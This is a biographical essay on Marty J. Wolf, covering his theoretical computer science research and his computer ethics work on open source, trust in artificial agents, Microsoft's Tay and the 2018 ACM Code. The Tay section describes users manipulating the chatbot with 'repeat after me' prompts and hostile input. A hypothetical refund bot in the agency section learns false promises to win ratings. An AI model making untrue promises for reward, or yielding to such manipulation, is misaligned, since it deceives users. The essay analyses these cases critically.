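# Marty J. Wolf: from theoretical computer science to computer ethics

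## Education and early research in theoretical computer science, to about 2000

Marty J. Wolf is professor emeritus of computer science at Bemidji State University, a public university in northern Minnesota, and has written about the ethics of computing since about 2002. Wolf and two co-authors used Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released and withdrew in 2016, as a case study in developers' responsibility. Wolf also helped revise the code of ethics that computing's main professional society adopted in 2018.

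Computer ethics is the study of how people should design, deploy and use computing, and who is responsible for the results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the international society of computing professionals and researchers. Its special interest group on computers and society, SIGCAS, publishes the newsletter *Computers and Society*. Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE) is an international conference series on the philosophical side of the field. ETHICOMP is another international conference series on computer ethics, less tied to philosophy.

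Wolf earned bachelor's degrees in chemistry and computer science from the University of Minnesota, Morris, and a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to a Bemidji State University lecture announcement, *Exploring Intersections of Academic Freedom and Technology Policies* (2016). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marty Joseph Wolf* dates the doctorate to 1990 and lists Eric Bach as his adviser. His dissertation was titled "Limited Nondeterminism in Parallel Models of Computation".

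### Limited nondeterminism

In an ordinary, deterministic program, each step follows from the one before. Theorists also study an imaginary kind of program that can, at certain points, write down a 0 or a 1 that nothing has determined. They call such a bit a guess. The program answers yes if at least one set of guesses leads to a yes, so chance plays no part in the answer. The idea suits problems like sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. NP, the best-known class of such problems, contains those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

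A parallel model describes a computer that does many things at once, and the standard example is the circuit. A circuit consists of layers of gates, and each gate combines a few bits from earlier layers into a new bit. The gates in a layer all work at the same time, so the number of layers (the depth) measures time and the number of gates (the size) measures hardware. A problem counts as easy to parallelize if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with depth at most a power of the logarithm of the input length. A nondeterministic circuit also has input wires for guess bits.

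For example, a circuit can use guess bits to test whether two eight-bit strings differ. Three guess bits are enough to name a position, from 000 to 111, and the rest of the circuit compares the two strings at that position. Eight copies of the circuit running in parallel, each with a different position fixed, remove the need to guess. OR gates combine their outputs, so the combined circuit outputs 1 exactly when some guess would have made the original circuit output 1.

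The same replacement works for any circuit with k guess bits. It requires 2^k copies, plus k more layers of OR gates to join them. A circuit with ten guess bits requires 1,024 copies, which might be practical to build, but one with a hundred requires about 10^30.

Whether guessing adds any power therefore depends on how fast k grows with the input length n. If k is a constant multiple of log n (logarithms here are to base 2), then 2^k is a fixed power of n, so a somewhat larger ordinary circuit can hold a copy for every possible guess, and guessing adds no power. If the number of guess bits can be any polynomial in n, even very shallow circuits can handle everything in NP. The guess bits can spell out both a solution and the output of every gate in the deep circuit that would normally check it. A shallow circuit can then compare every gate's output with its inputs, all at the same time, and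 accept if everything fits. Unlimited guessing thus removes the distinction between shallow and deep circuits that makes parallel models worth studying, so anyone who wants to combine guessing with parallelism has to limit the number of guess bits.

Cases such as log² n guess bits fall between the two extremes, with too many bits to replace efficiently and far too few for the trick. Researchers treated the number of guesses as a resource to measure, like time or memory, and by the mid-1990s they had enough results for a survey, *Limited nondeterminism* (Goldsmith, Levy and Mundhenk, 1996).

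### The quasigroup result

Four years after the doctorate, Wolf published *Nondeterministic circuits, space complexity and quasigroups* (1994), a sole-author article in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science*. It concerns the problem of deciding whether two n by n quasigroup multiplication tables are the same table under different names for the elements, which needs only about log² n guesses. A quasigroup is a set with a multiplication whose table is a Latin square, meaning that every element appears exactly once in each row and each column, as in a completed sudoku. Unlike a group, a quasigroup need not have an identity element, and (ab)c may differ from a(bc).

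Trying every renaming is infeasible, since there are about 10^2,640 of them for n = 1,024. Chattopadhyay, Torán and Wagner (2010), in *Graph Isomorphism is not AC0 reducible to Group Isomorphism*, trace a faster method, which uses generators, back to Robert Tarjan. It starts with one element and multiplies until nothing new appears, then adds a missing element and multiplies again, repeating until no elements are missing. Each addition at least doubles the collection, so about log n elements generate the whole quasigroup. Where a renaming sends the generators determines where it sends everything else. Each of the log n generators needs log n bits to record its destination, for a total of log² n bits. For n = 1,024 that is 10 generators, 100 bits and about 10^30 candidates. Testing every candidate takes roughly n^(log n) time, which is still more than polynomial.

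According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis placed the problem among those that a polynomial-time machine can solve with about log² n guesses. Wolf's result is stronger. Once the guessed bits have fixed the generators and their destinations, the remaining task is to check that this partial renaming extends consistently to the entire table. Wolf showed that a circuit of polynomial size and depth proportional to log² n can do this, so the check can be done quickly in parallel.

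Wolf also proved that an ordinary deterministic machine can solve the problem in memory proportional to log² n. The machine can use a counter of log² n bits to step through all the guesses, reusing the same memory each time, and can evaluate a circuit of that depth in about the same space by following one branch at a time. For n = 1,024, the two tables have over a million entries each, while the working memory is a modest multiple of 100 bits. The running time remains enormous. Other researchers had obtained this memory bound for groups in 1976, and Wolf's article extended it to the less orderly quasigroups.

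Wolf's article was an early step in work on the quasigroup problem that others have taken a good deal further. Its circuit bound stood until 2010, when Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the log² n guess bits but cut the depth to about log log n. They used gates with any number of inputs and a special kind of generating sequence that lets a circuit produce every element in very few steps. Circuits that shallow cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so the three researchers concluded that graph isomorphism, the better-known problem of matching two networks, is strictly harder than the quasigroup problem, at least when problems are compared by very simple translations between them. They also noted that nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for the quasigroup problem. Collins, Grochow and colleagues (2024) have since taken the question to circuits of constant depth, where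 the number of layers does not grow with the input.

### Bemidji State and the work on tournaments

Wolf joined Bemidji State University in August 1998 and received tenure in August 2000, according to the university's *IFO Seniority Roster* (2013). The five other tenured professors on the roster who started in the same month waited between three and five years for tenure. Wolf probably arrived with an academic record, since by January 2015 the university was crediting Wolf with "over 25 years" of teaching undergraduate computer science, which goes back well before 1998. The university's biographies don't say when or where that teaching began.

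The job was mainly undergraduate teaching in a small unit. The 2013 roster lists three people under computer science, in a department shared with mathematics. The university had no graduate program in computer science. However, according to Bemidji State University's *Graduate Computer Science Course Descriptions*, students in related programs could take some courses for graduate credit, with Wolf as coordinator.

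Wolf found a co-author on graph theory, the mathematician Randy Westhoff, in the department they shared. He had started working on the subject earlier. Bemidji State University's *Professor Explores Ethical Considerations of Augmented Reality* (2015) places his graph theory work after a period in bioinformatics, but the dblp bibliography page *Marty J. Wolf* lists his first paper on graph theory, with David Haglin, in 1996, and a second in 1999.

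In both papers, Haglin and Wolf studied convex sets in tournaments. In mathematics, a tournament is a set of points with exactly one arrow between every two of them, like the results of a round-robin contest without draws. In geometry, a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a tournament, a chain of two arrows replaces the line. If Ann beat Bob and Bob beat Cara, a convex set that contains Ann and Cara must also contain Bob. The smallest convex set that contains a group of players is their hull, and one finds it by adding in-between players until none are left.

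In the simplest tournament, the players fall into a perfect ranking and the higher always beats the lower. The convex sets are then the unbroken stretches of the ranking, and the top and bottom players of a stretch determine it. For example, the hull of the first and fourth players is the first four. In every tournament, each convex set is the hull of at most two of its members. Parker, Westhoff and Wolf (2009) explain in *Convex Independence and the Structure of Clone-Free Multipartite Tournaments* that Haglin and Wolf used this fact to build an algorithm for listing all the convex sets. It is enough to look at the hulls of the pairs, along with the single players and the empty set. With 20 players, there are only 190 pairs, compared with over a million possible subsets.

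The later papers, which Wolf wrote with Westhoff and Darren Parker between 2006 and 2009, move to contests where the players belong to teams and teammates do not meet. Here two members may no longer be enough to generate a convex set. The number one might need is the rank, defined as the size of the largest set in which no member lies in the hull of the others. Parker and colleagues compared the rank with two older measures from geometry:

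- The Radon number is the size of the largest set that nobody can split into two parts with overlapping hulls.
- The Helly number is the size of the largest set for which the hulls one gets by leaving out each member in turn have no point common to all of them.

In any system of convex sets, the Helly number is at most the Radon number, which is at most the rank. In the ordinary plane, the Helly and Radon numbers are both three, but the rank is unlimited because a convexly independent set can contain any number of points on a circle. Parker and colleagues proved that all three numbers are equal when there are exactly two teams and no two players have identical results. With more teams, they proved only that the Helly and Radon numbers are equal if the rank is at least four or the Helly number is at least three.

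This is specialist mathematics with a small readership, but people still use it. *On the hull and interval numbers of oriented graphs* (2022) applies the two-player fact to larger networks that contain tournaments, and *The Monophonic Directed Convexities* (2026) cites four of Wolf's tournament papers.

### Evolutionary trees

Wolf came to bioinformatics through a visiting fellowship at the Australian National University, where, by the university's account, Wolf's research first became interdisciplinary. The main product was *TrExML*, a computer program for reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA, and the accompanying paper (Wolf, Easteal and colleagues, 2000).

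The aim is to find the branching tree that best explains how DNA sequences from different species came to differ. The maximum-likelihood method assumes a model of how DNA mutates, computes how probable the observed sequences would be under each candidate tree, and selects the tree with the highest probability. Ten sequences allow about two million trees, but twenty allow about 2 × 10^20, which is too many for any program to score.

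A common shortcut is stepwise addition. It starts with three sequences, for which only one tree exists, tries the fourth on every branch, keeps the best result, and repeats the process for each remaining sequence. This is fast, but it examines a tiny part of the possibilities and produces a single tree. Wolf and colleagues objected both to the narrow search and to the aim of finding only one tree. If the best tree pairs species A with B, and another tree that pairs B with C fits the data almost as well, a biologist who sees only the first will be too confident about the pairing. Their "Advanced Stepwise Addition Algorithm" searches more widely to find the near-optimal trees too. In their tests it found more of these than fastDNAml, a similar program. A companion program, TreeGen, generates trees for other software to score. The team offered both programs and the test data for download from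 one server at Bemidji and one in Canberra.

Wolf then co-wrote two conference papers in 2002 with Alexandros Stamatakis, Thomas Ludwig and Harald Meier on AxML, a faster program. It scores each tree more quickly, on both single and parallel machines, by reusing results where parts of the sequences match.

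## The move into computer ethics with Grodzinsky and Miller, about 2002 to 2016

Wolf did most of his work on computer ethics with two other computer scientists, Frances Grodzinsky and Keith Miller. Grodzinsky worked at Sacred Heart University in Fairfield, Connecticut. Miller, already known for a random number generator named after him, was at the University of Illinois Springfield and later moved to the University of Missouri-St. Louis.

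The collaboration began with open source software, programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. In early 2002, Wolf and Miller sat on a panel with Kevin Bowyer and Donald Gotterbarn at a computer science education conference in the Cincinnati area. Wolf, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), *Open source software*, is a two-page summary of the panel. Grodzinsky joined them the following year, and the first paper by all three was Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2003), *Ethical Issues in Open Source Software*.

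Wolf changed fields gradually. He published papers on tournaments until 2009, and the bibliography site csauthors.net lists two papers from 2006, on software reliability and on professional responsibility in software development. The 2015 Bemidji State University profile mentions the move into ethics but gives no reason for it.

### Open source software

In the 2003 paper, Wolf and his two co-authors compared the autonomy of open source developers to that of university faculty, since both can choose their own projects. They also responded to Helen Nissenbaum's concerns about accountability. She had argued that when many people contribute to a program, it is hard to tell who is to blame for a fault, and that people come to accept bugs as inevitable. Wolf and his co-authors replied that in open source projects people can trace pieces of code to particular contributors, and that other developers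 are unlikely to accept careless work. They admitted that only evidence could settle whether being held to account by a group works as well as individual responsibility. Their evidence was anecdotal, mainly the reputation of the Linux operating system and the popularity of Apache, a free program that ran 63% of web servers in August 2002.

Gotterbarn had also raised the problem that open source developers cannot withdraw a program from someone who uses it for a morally objectionable purpose, because the license lets anyone use it. Grodzinsky and colleagues thought that requiring developers to police users would be too demanding. The maker of an operating system or a graphics package cannot know what each customer will do with it and has no special authority to judge them. They added that they knew of no commercial vendor that policed its customers either, beyond making sure they had paid.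 Wolf returned to downstream use after 2019.

The three returned to licensing in Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2009), *Free, Source-Code-Available, or Proprietary*. They argued that the ethical case for free software varies with the kind of software, and that people need to make it again when society starts using a kind of software in a new way. They wanted both free and proprietary software to flourish, on the utilitarian ground that this would do the most good.

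### Who answers for an artificial agent?

By 2008, Wolf and his co-authors were also writing about artificial agents, which are software or software-run machines that act without step-by-step human direction. They were responding to Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that some of these agents are moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders proposed three tests for agency, setting aside the usual philosophical question of whether a machine could have a mind or free will. An agent must be interactive, meaning it changes state in response to something outside it; autonomous, meaning it can also change state without a prompt; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system passes depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features one chooses to observe. They then define morality as a threshold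 on those features. For a program that controls a drug pump, the threshold might be a maximum dose. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action crosses it. On this account, a program, an animal or an organization can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used the same method to reach a different conclusion. They compared two levels of abstraction, the user's view and the designer's, and pictured the agent's program as a table of rules. They then asked whether an agent could change its own program so much that its designer would no longer be responsible for what it did.

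A shop's chatbot with three rules can illustrate the argument:

| Situation | Reply |
|---|---|
| First question about a refund | Refunds take five days. |
| Second question about a refund | I'm sorry about the wait. I'll find a colleague. |
| Anything else | I can only help with refunds. |

A customer who asks twice gets a warmer answer the second time. To the customer, the bot seems to have noticed their impatience and adapted. The designer can see that the bot only counts questions and that both replies were in its unmodifiable table from the start. Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that an agent of this kind is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behavior. If refunds really take ten days and the first row of the table says otherwise, the person who wrote that row is responsible for the mistake.

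Now suppose the designer lets the bot reword the first reply to get better customer ratings, but locks the other two rows. This makes the table modifiable. The designer can't predict how the first reply will read next month, but knows which row can change and what will drive the change.

With a fully modifiable table, the bot could rewrite every row and even its own method of rewriting. It might find that customers give the highest ratings to "Your refund will arrive today" and start to promise this to everyone, although it is false and no person wrote it. Such an agent could meet all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Grodzinsky and colleagues allowed for this, calling the abilities involved "learning*" and "intentionality*", but still held that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility". In the example, the designer decided to reward high ratings, let the bot write its own replies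 and released it without checking whether they were true, and the bot's later changes don't undo those decisions.

Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this. They had separated moral agency from responsibility, so they could call the false promise an evil act by the bot and still hold the designer responsible. The sharper disagreement is about the fixed table, where the bot may look like an agent to its user but not to its designer. Wolf and his co-authors gave priority to the designer's view. That makes sense for deciding who should be responsible for the bot, because the designer can inspect and change the table. For other purposes, such as describing how the bot affects its customers, one could reasonably choose the user's view.

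### Behavior nobody foresaw

The obvious reply is that nobody can answer for behavior they could not foresee. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Deborah Johnson, who had co-written a computer ethics textbook with Miller, traces this argument to two philosophers. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over the machines' actions to fairly take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that as weapons become more autonomous, they can make more choices that their programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, until it is no longer fair to hold the programmers responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

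Several writers reject the premise that responsibility requires control. Johnson cites Santoro and colleagues, who point out that people already answer for some outcomes they could not control. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's job. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* adds that a responsibility gap could only arise if people chose to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without any practice that makes someone responsible for them.

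The argument from foresight works best against blame for a particular outcome. The refund bot's designer could not have predicted the exact sentence, but could have predicted that a bot rewarded for pleasing customers would sometimes please them with something untrue. The designer can fairly be blamed for ignoring that risk. If the designer could not have foreseen even the general kind of harm, blame seems unfair, though the designer could still have a duty to withdraw the bot, repair it and compensate the customers. The 2008 conclusion is therefore convincing if "responsibility" includes duties like these, but much harder to defend if the word always means guilt.

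It is also slightly at odds with the 2003 paper, where Wolf and his co-authors excused developers partly because they could not know how others would use their software. One possible answer is that a person who misuses a program makes their own decision and can be blamed for it, whereas no such person comes between a designer and an agent's actions. But an agent that learns from its users falls between these two cases, because the users help to write its rules. Wolf and his co-authors discussed one such agent, Microsoft's Tay, in 2017.

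### Trust in artificial agents

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf next considered what kind of agent a developer ought to build. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust: "Would You Buy a Used Car From This Artificial ..."* (2011), they thought that research on trust paid too much attention to agents already in use and too little to the people who made them.

They adapted a definition of trust from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Trusting someone means deciding to leave something important to them, at some risk and in the hope of some gain. The trusted party doesn't have to know about it, and good results encourage more trust. Either party can be a person or an artificial agent. In a program, the decision might be a simple if-then rule. Taddeo had suggested measuring trustworthiness by the share of past actions that succeeded. With a threshold of 95%, a purchasing agent would buy from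 a seller who had delivered 97 of the last 100 orders, but not from a cheaper one who had delivered 90.

The paper's model of trust borrows from object-oriented programming, in which programmers define a general class and then subclasses that inherit its features and add their own. Here the general class is trust of every kind, and its features include social norms and recommendations from other people. The two subclasses are face-to-face trust, which adds physical closeness, and e-trust, which arises through digital communication. A robot is involved in face-to-face trust when it talks to someone in the same room and in e-trust when it telephones them.

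The full model classifies trust by whether the trusting party is human or artificial, whether the trusted party is human or artificial, and whether they communicate in person or electronically. This gives eight subclasses, and ordinary trust between two people who meet is only one of them. A developer then has to describe the particular situation, because one subclass can include relationships as different as a three-year-old trusting her mother to feed her and an employee trusting her employer to pay her. The model works as a checklist that helps developers notice what they need to ask about an agent, but they can't use it to determine how much trust the agent deserves.

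Wolf and his co-authors used it to examine three types of interaction:

- **A person trusts an agent.** Their main example was robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask automated search programs to stay away from certain pages. Nothing forces the programs to obey, yet a 2007 survey found the file on more than 38% of the sites it examined. The authors took this as a huge demonstration of trust. But the file costs almost nothing to post, so an owner might add it without expecting much. They were on firmer ground about change. Software can rewrite itself several times during one slow conversation with a person, so past experience with an agent may be a poor guide to how it will behave next. They asked at what point it becomes a different agent, and whether its users should hear about the change.
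- **An agent trusts a person.** People often judge each other by vague impressions, but a developer has to turn such judgments into explicit criteria, which can be unfair. The authors imagined someone losing a loan because an agent relied on data from a deep recession, with no way to get an explanation.
- **Agents trust each other.** Here they wanted developers to make decisions traceable, so that people could investigate disputes and undo injustices. If a company's methods were a trade secret, it could show them to a regulator or an independent consultant.

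They preferred agents to be "boringly predictable". A developer can test a fixed program before release, but not every program a self-modifying agent might become. Built-in safeguards may not help, since the agent might modify those too. They therefore wanted strict limits on self-modification after release, and limits on neural networks, whose decisions can be very hard to explain. They also doubted that making agents more humanlike would make them more trustworthy, because the added complexity brings more faults and makes the agent harder to understand.

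Developers nonetheless built today's chatbots on very large neural networks. Most of these networks stay fixed between updates, so the warning about self-modification applies to them less directly than the warning about opacity. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024) revised the model to account for these chatbots in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*. The 2011 definition assumed that an agent's programming would state risk and trust as numbers or categories, but a generative chatbot's programming usually does not. Wolf and his colleagues also added four subclasses for electronic exchanges in which one party may not know whether the other is human.

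### Deception by design

A developer who wants people to trust an agent can try to earn that trust or trick them into it. In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) asked what deception is and when a developer may build it into a product. Under this framing, the developer has to justify the deception. They also asked whether people are right to trust a technology because it enchants them, and how deception changes when artificial agents take part in it.

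In a test case from their 2011 paper, a developer makes an agent seem to change slowly, as people do, while its program is changing very fast. Users might find the agent more comfortable to deal with, but they would misjudge how far they could rely on their past experience with it. A poker program that bluffs also misleads people, but it is easier to defend. Its opponents expect it to bluff as part of the game, and unlike the first agent, it doesn't mislead them about what they are dealing with.

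### Trust or mere reliance?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting machines, because a machine can fail us but cannot betray us as a friend does by breaking a promise. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable, but only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. Present AI systems cannot do this, so people should place their trust in those who can, and who can take responsibility.

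Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, applies a similar argument to research. Scientists depend on each other through trust between responsible people. They can rely on an AI application but not trust it, and they rely on it blindly if they can't see how it works. Koskinen cites Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2020), *Trust in Artificial Agents*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, as an example of work that allows for trust in AI. Koskinen objects that this literature typically disregards the arguments about why relationships of trust matter in science.

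The chapter continues an approach that Wolf and his co-authors had set out by 2011, and their reply to the objection has to come mainly from that earlier work. In an abstract for a paper on the model, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had themselves complained that writers mixed up "trust", "e-trust" and "reliance". Their solution was a broad definition that does not depend on feelings or motives. In 2011 they were interested in behavior that would look like trust to an outside observer, and they declined to claim that a program experiences trust as a person does.

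This is a workable definition for a developer, but it doesn't answer the objection. An alarm clock also fits the definition, since a sleeper leaves an important task to the clock, takes a risk, hopes to benefit and grows more confident each morning that it rings. The objectors would call that reliance, and the definition gives no reason to call it anything more. Charles Ess notes in another chapter of the handbook that even Taddeo recognizes that trust among machines is trust in a limited sense.

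The two sides disagree less in practice than it seems, since both want people to consider who made the machine. But the objectors have a good point about the word "trust", because someone who talks about trusting a chatbot may come to expect loyalty from it and forget about the company behind it. This is a version of the problem Wolf and his co-authors described in 2008, when they warned against judging an agent only from the user's point of view.

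*Generative AI is untrustworthy* presents a different challenge, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the word. It argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so people who trust it do not gain knowledge by doing so.

### Conferences and journals

By 2016 Wolf was also on the steering committee of the computer ethics conference ETHICOMP and the editorial advisory board of the *Journal of Information, Communication and Society*, according to Bemidji State University. The university probably meant the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, which published the 2003 paper on open source and, in 2019, a guest editorial that Wolf wrote or co-wrote.

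At a CEPE conference in Paris, Wolf and several colleagues presented a paper on Google Glass (glasses with a small built-in display) and similar devices. He repeated the talk at Bemidji in February 2015. It started from the fact that two people in the same room can usually assume they see much the same things. If one wears a device that adds images to the scene, the other can no longer assume this. Wolf asked whether designers should protect the shared view, perhaps by letting each person see what the other sees, or whether people should learn to live without it. According to Bemidji State University, he drew on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a wall take them for reality.

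Csauthors.net lists six papers by Wolf in the SIGCAS newsletter between 2009 and 2017. One, from 2012, is about "the rules", a set of principles on moral responsibility for computing products written by a group organized by Miller. By 2016 Wolf was also vice chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics.

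## Microsoft's Tay and the revision of the ACM Code of Ethics, 2016 to 2018

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a flippant 19-year-old, on Twitter and other services. The company wanted it to learn conversational habits from the people who talked to it. Tay soon posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Some were racist, sexist or anti-Semitic, and Microsoft took the bot offline within 24 hours.

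Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Its head of research, Peter Lee, then apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the company had filtered Tay, stress-tested it and tried it with varied groups of users, but that attackers had found a vulnerability. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test a week after the launch, and it tweeted about drugs.

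A commentary from the Future of Life Institute noted that people tended to blame the trolls more than the designers for Tay's behavior, but Wolf and his co-authors were mainly interested in the designers.

### Learning software

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky published *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* in the SIGCAS newsletter in September 2017 and in the *ORBIT Journal* that October. They defined learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argued that developers who let it interact with the public have duties beyond those for ordinary software.

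Developers normally test a program against a specification before releasing it, and the code then stays the same until they update it. When a user reports a fault, someone on the team understands the code well enough to find and fix the cause. Wolf and his co-authors pointed out that learning software keeps changing after testing. It also typically contains a neural network, and its developers may not know which part of the network produced a particular reply or how to correct it quickly.

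Suppose a shop tests its refund bot with 10,000 questions on Monday and finds no false promises. If the bot changes its replies on Tuesday to please customers, the shop can't rely much on Monday's test to predict what the bot will promise on Wednesday.

Wolf and his co-authors wrote in 2008 that ignorance of an agent's future behavior is itself an ethical lapse. In 2017 they argued that Microsoft, even if it could not foresee this particular attack, should have expected Tay to do something unexpected and reduced the risk before release, rather than only reacting by shutting Tay down afterward.

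Their argument shows that testing cannot give certainty, but it can still reveal a lot about how a program learns. A developer could give copies of a bot to people whose job is to corrupt it and see what they manage to do. Microsoft's stress tests either did not include this attack or did not lead to an adequate defense.

### How much had Tay learned?

Many of Tay's tweets were copied from users, although the paper treats the tweets as a result of learning. Anyone who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post whatever came next. IFLScience concluded that Tay had parroted its users without absorbing their bigotry. The journalist James Vincent, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), agreed that many of the nastiest tweets were copies but found others that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism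 from Hitler. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Tay also posted one admiring and one transphobic comment about Caitlyn Jenner, and no user had asked it to repeat either.

So Tay could produce offensive text without dictation, but that does not prove that its users had taught it to. Some of the offensive material may have been in the public data from which Microsoft built Tay, although Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered that data. The public evidence is not enough to sort the tweets into those that came from dictation, the original data and later learning. Wikipedia notes that it is not publicly known whether even the repeating was a built-in ability or one Tay acquired.

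If Microsoft did build it in, it was a fixed rule, and an ordinary test with a hostile user would have exposed the problem. Microsoft would then be more clearly at fault for missing something easy to predict. But Tay would be weaker evidence for the paper's general claim that learning software always has this sort of vulnerability.

The definition also leaves out most of today's chatbots, because their weights (the numbers in the network that determine their replies) stay fixed between updates. Such a chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because its input includes everything the user has written, but its program does not change. Developers can therefore test the same network that the public will use, which they could not do with learning software. They still can't try every conversation or reliably trace a bad reply to its cause. If a company trains its next version on users' conversations,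 the product does change in response to its interactions, but the company can test each version before releasing it.

### Monitoring and deception

Wolf and his co-authors thought Microsoft should at least have had people watching Tay for its first 24 hours. They claimed that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers would not have known whether their attack had worked.

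This is only true if someone approved each tweet before it appeared. A person watching the account could have stopped Tay sooner, but only after the public had seen something offensive. Mind Matters puts Tay's time online at about 16 hours, an average of 100 tweets a minute. Nine people working at the same time could have approved every tweet in advance, since reading 96,000 tweets at five seconds each takes about 133 hours. Replies would have been slower, and Microsoft would have needed more reviewers as Tay became more popular. For a one-day experiment by a company of Microsoft's size, that seems reasonable.

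The charge of deception is weaker. A statement on Tay's account identified it as a bot, but users had to make an effort to find it, while a picture of a young white woman appeared beside every tweet. Wolf and his co-authors called this an attempt at implicit deception, which Microsoft needed to justify by the standard they had set in 2015. Someone who saw a single tweet could well have taken Tay for a person. But the users who told it to repeat slogans probably knew it was a bot, so the picture does little to explain what went wrong.

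### Four demands on developers

The paper ends with four "imperatives", which draw on Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed morality. Floridi observes that most actions are morally neutral or nearly so, but many lean slightly toward good or evil. He wants social and technical arrangements that combine the slightly good actions and isolate the slightly bad ones. Tay did the reverse when it gave a few hostile users a large audience. Wolf and his co-authors argue that the developers, the software and the people who train it all share some responsibility, and that the developers can design such arrangements.

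They therefore wanted developers to control the environment in which the software first learns. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers, regulated what they said to Tay and varied the conditions, as in other scientific experiments. Some of the volunteers would have needed instructions to attack Tay, to show how it responds to people who behave badly.

The paper offered Candid as a better model. Candid was a social media platform whose software learned to classify posts and held back the most negative. The software published nothing of its own, and the authors thought that any harm would fall on a single user, who could appeal. This was too optimistic, because a program that only classifies can also harm many people if enough users set out to mislead it. In a fictional case in ACM's 2018 booklet on its code of ethics, activists send false feedback to a web filter for schools and libraries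 until it blocks pages about vaccination, climate change and gay marriage.

Wolf and his co-authors also called for better law and for something like institutional review boards, the committees that review university research on people before it begins. They thought such a board would probably have objected to Tay. They compared the case with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white tractor-trailer from the sky. The autopilot was not learning software, but the crash showed that an experiment in public can put people at risk without their consent, since the truck driver, unlike the Tesla driver, had not chosen to use the system.

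The proposal is broad because the authors wanted review for all learning software that interacts with the public. This would include a spam filter that adjusts itself when people mark messages as junk. The paper describes such software as not yet in widespread use, although spam filters were already widely used in 2017, and it gives no way to separate the trivial cases from the dangerous ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, test their models. This resembles what Wolf and his co-authors proposed, though the comparison is this report's. The companies chose to do this, whereas Wolf and his co-authors wanted review for every developer of learning software that interacts with the public.

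A review board needs information, so the paper also required unusual openness from developers, above all about what they do not know. Wolf returned to this theme in a talk for ACM, *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*. In the slides, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) mock companies that vouch for their own tests but refuse to show them because the system is proprietary.

Finally, the authors asked for more testing, more filtering, more safety features and a longer wait before releasing learning software to the public. This is sensible but hard to apply, because Microsoft could reply that it had already filtered and tested Tay a good deal. To use the advice as a standard, someone has to decide how much is enough, and the authors left that to best practices that the profession had yet to develop.

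### Rewriting the Code

The Tay paper cited a principle from ACM's 1992 Code of Ethics that requires thorough evaluations of computer systems and their risks. By then Wolf was helping to replace that code.

The 1992 Code was written when the Web was new. It replaced rules about particular technologies with broad principles and was meant more to educate members than to monitor them, as Miller, Wolf and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making a Positive Impact*. They say the Code needed an update because computing had changed and now reached into almost every part of people's lives. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) was also receiving many questions about artificial intelligence and robotics.

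ACM's council asked COPE to prepare the new version, and COPE organized an international task force. Don Gotterbarn chaired its seven-member executive committee, which included Wolf and Miller. Wolf was vice chair of COPE in 2016 and was co-chairing it with Gotterbarn by the time the new Code appeared.

The task force published three drafts for comment, and Wolf co-wrote the article that introduced each one in *Communications of the ACM*. People could respond online, by email or at workshops, and their comments changed the text. Under Draft 1, members were not to "discriminate unfairly". Critics saw a loophole for anyone who considered their own discrimination fair, and the task force removed "unfairly" in Draft 2 (Brinkman, Flick and colleagues, 2017, *Listening to Professional Voices*).

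Other commenters thought the rule against harm prohibited military work. Draft 3 therefore allowed intentional harm if those responsible made sure it was ethically justified. According to a note in ACM (2017), a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, the addition makes clear that the Code does not prohibit work in the defense industry.

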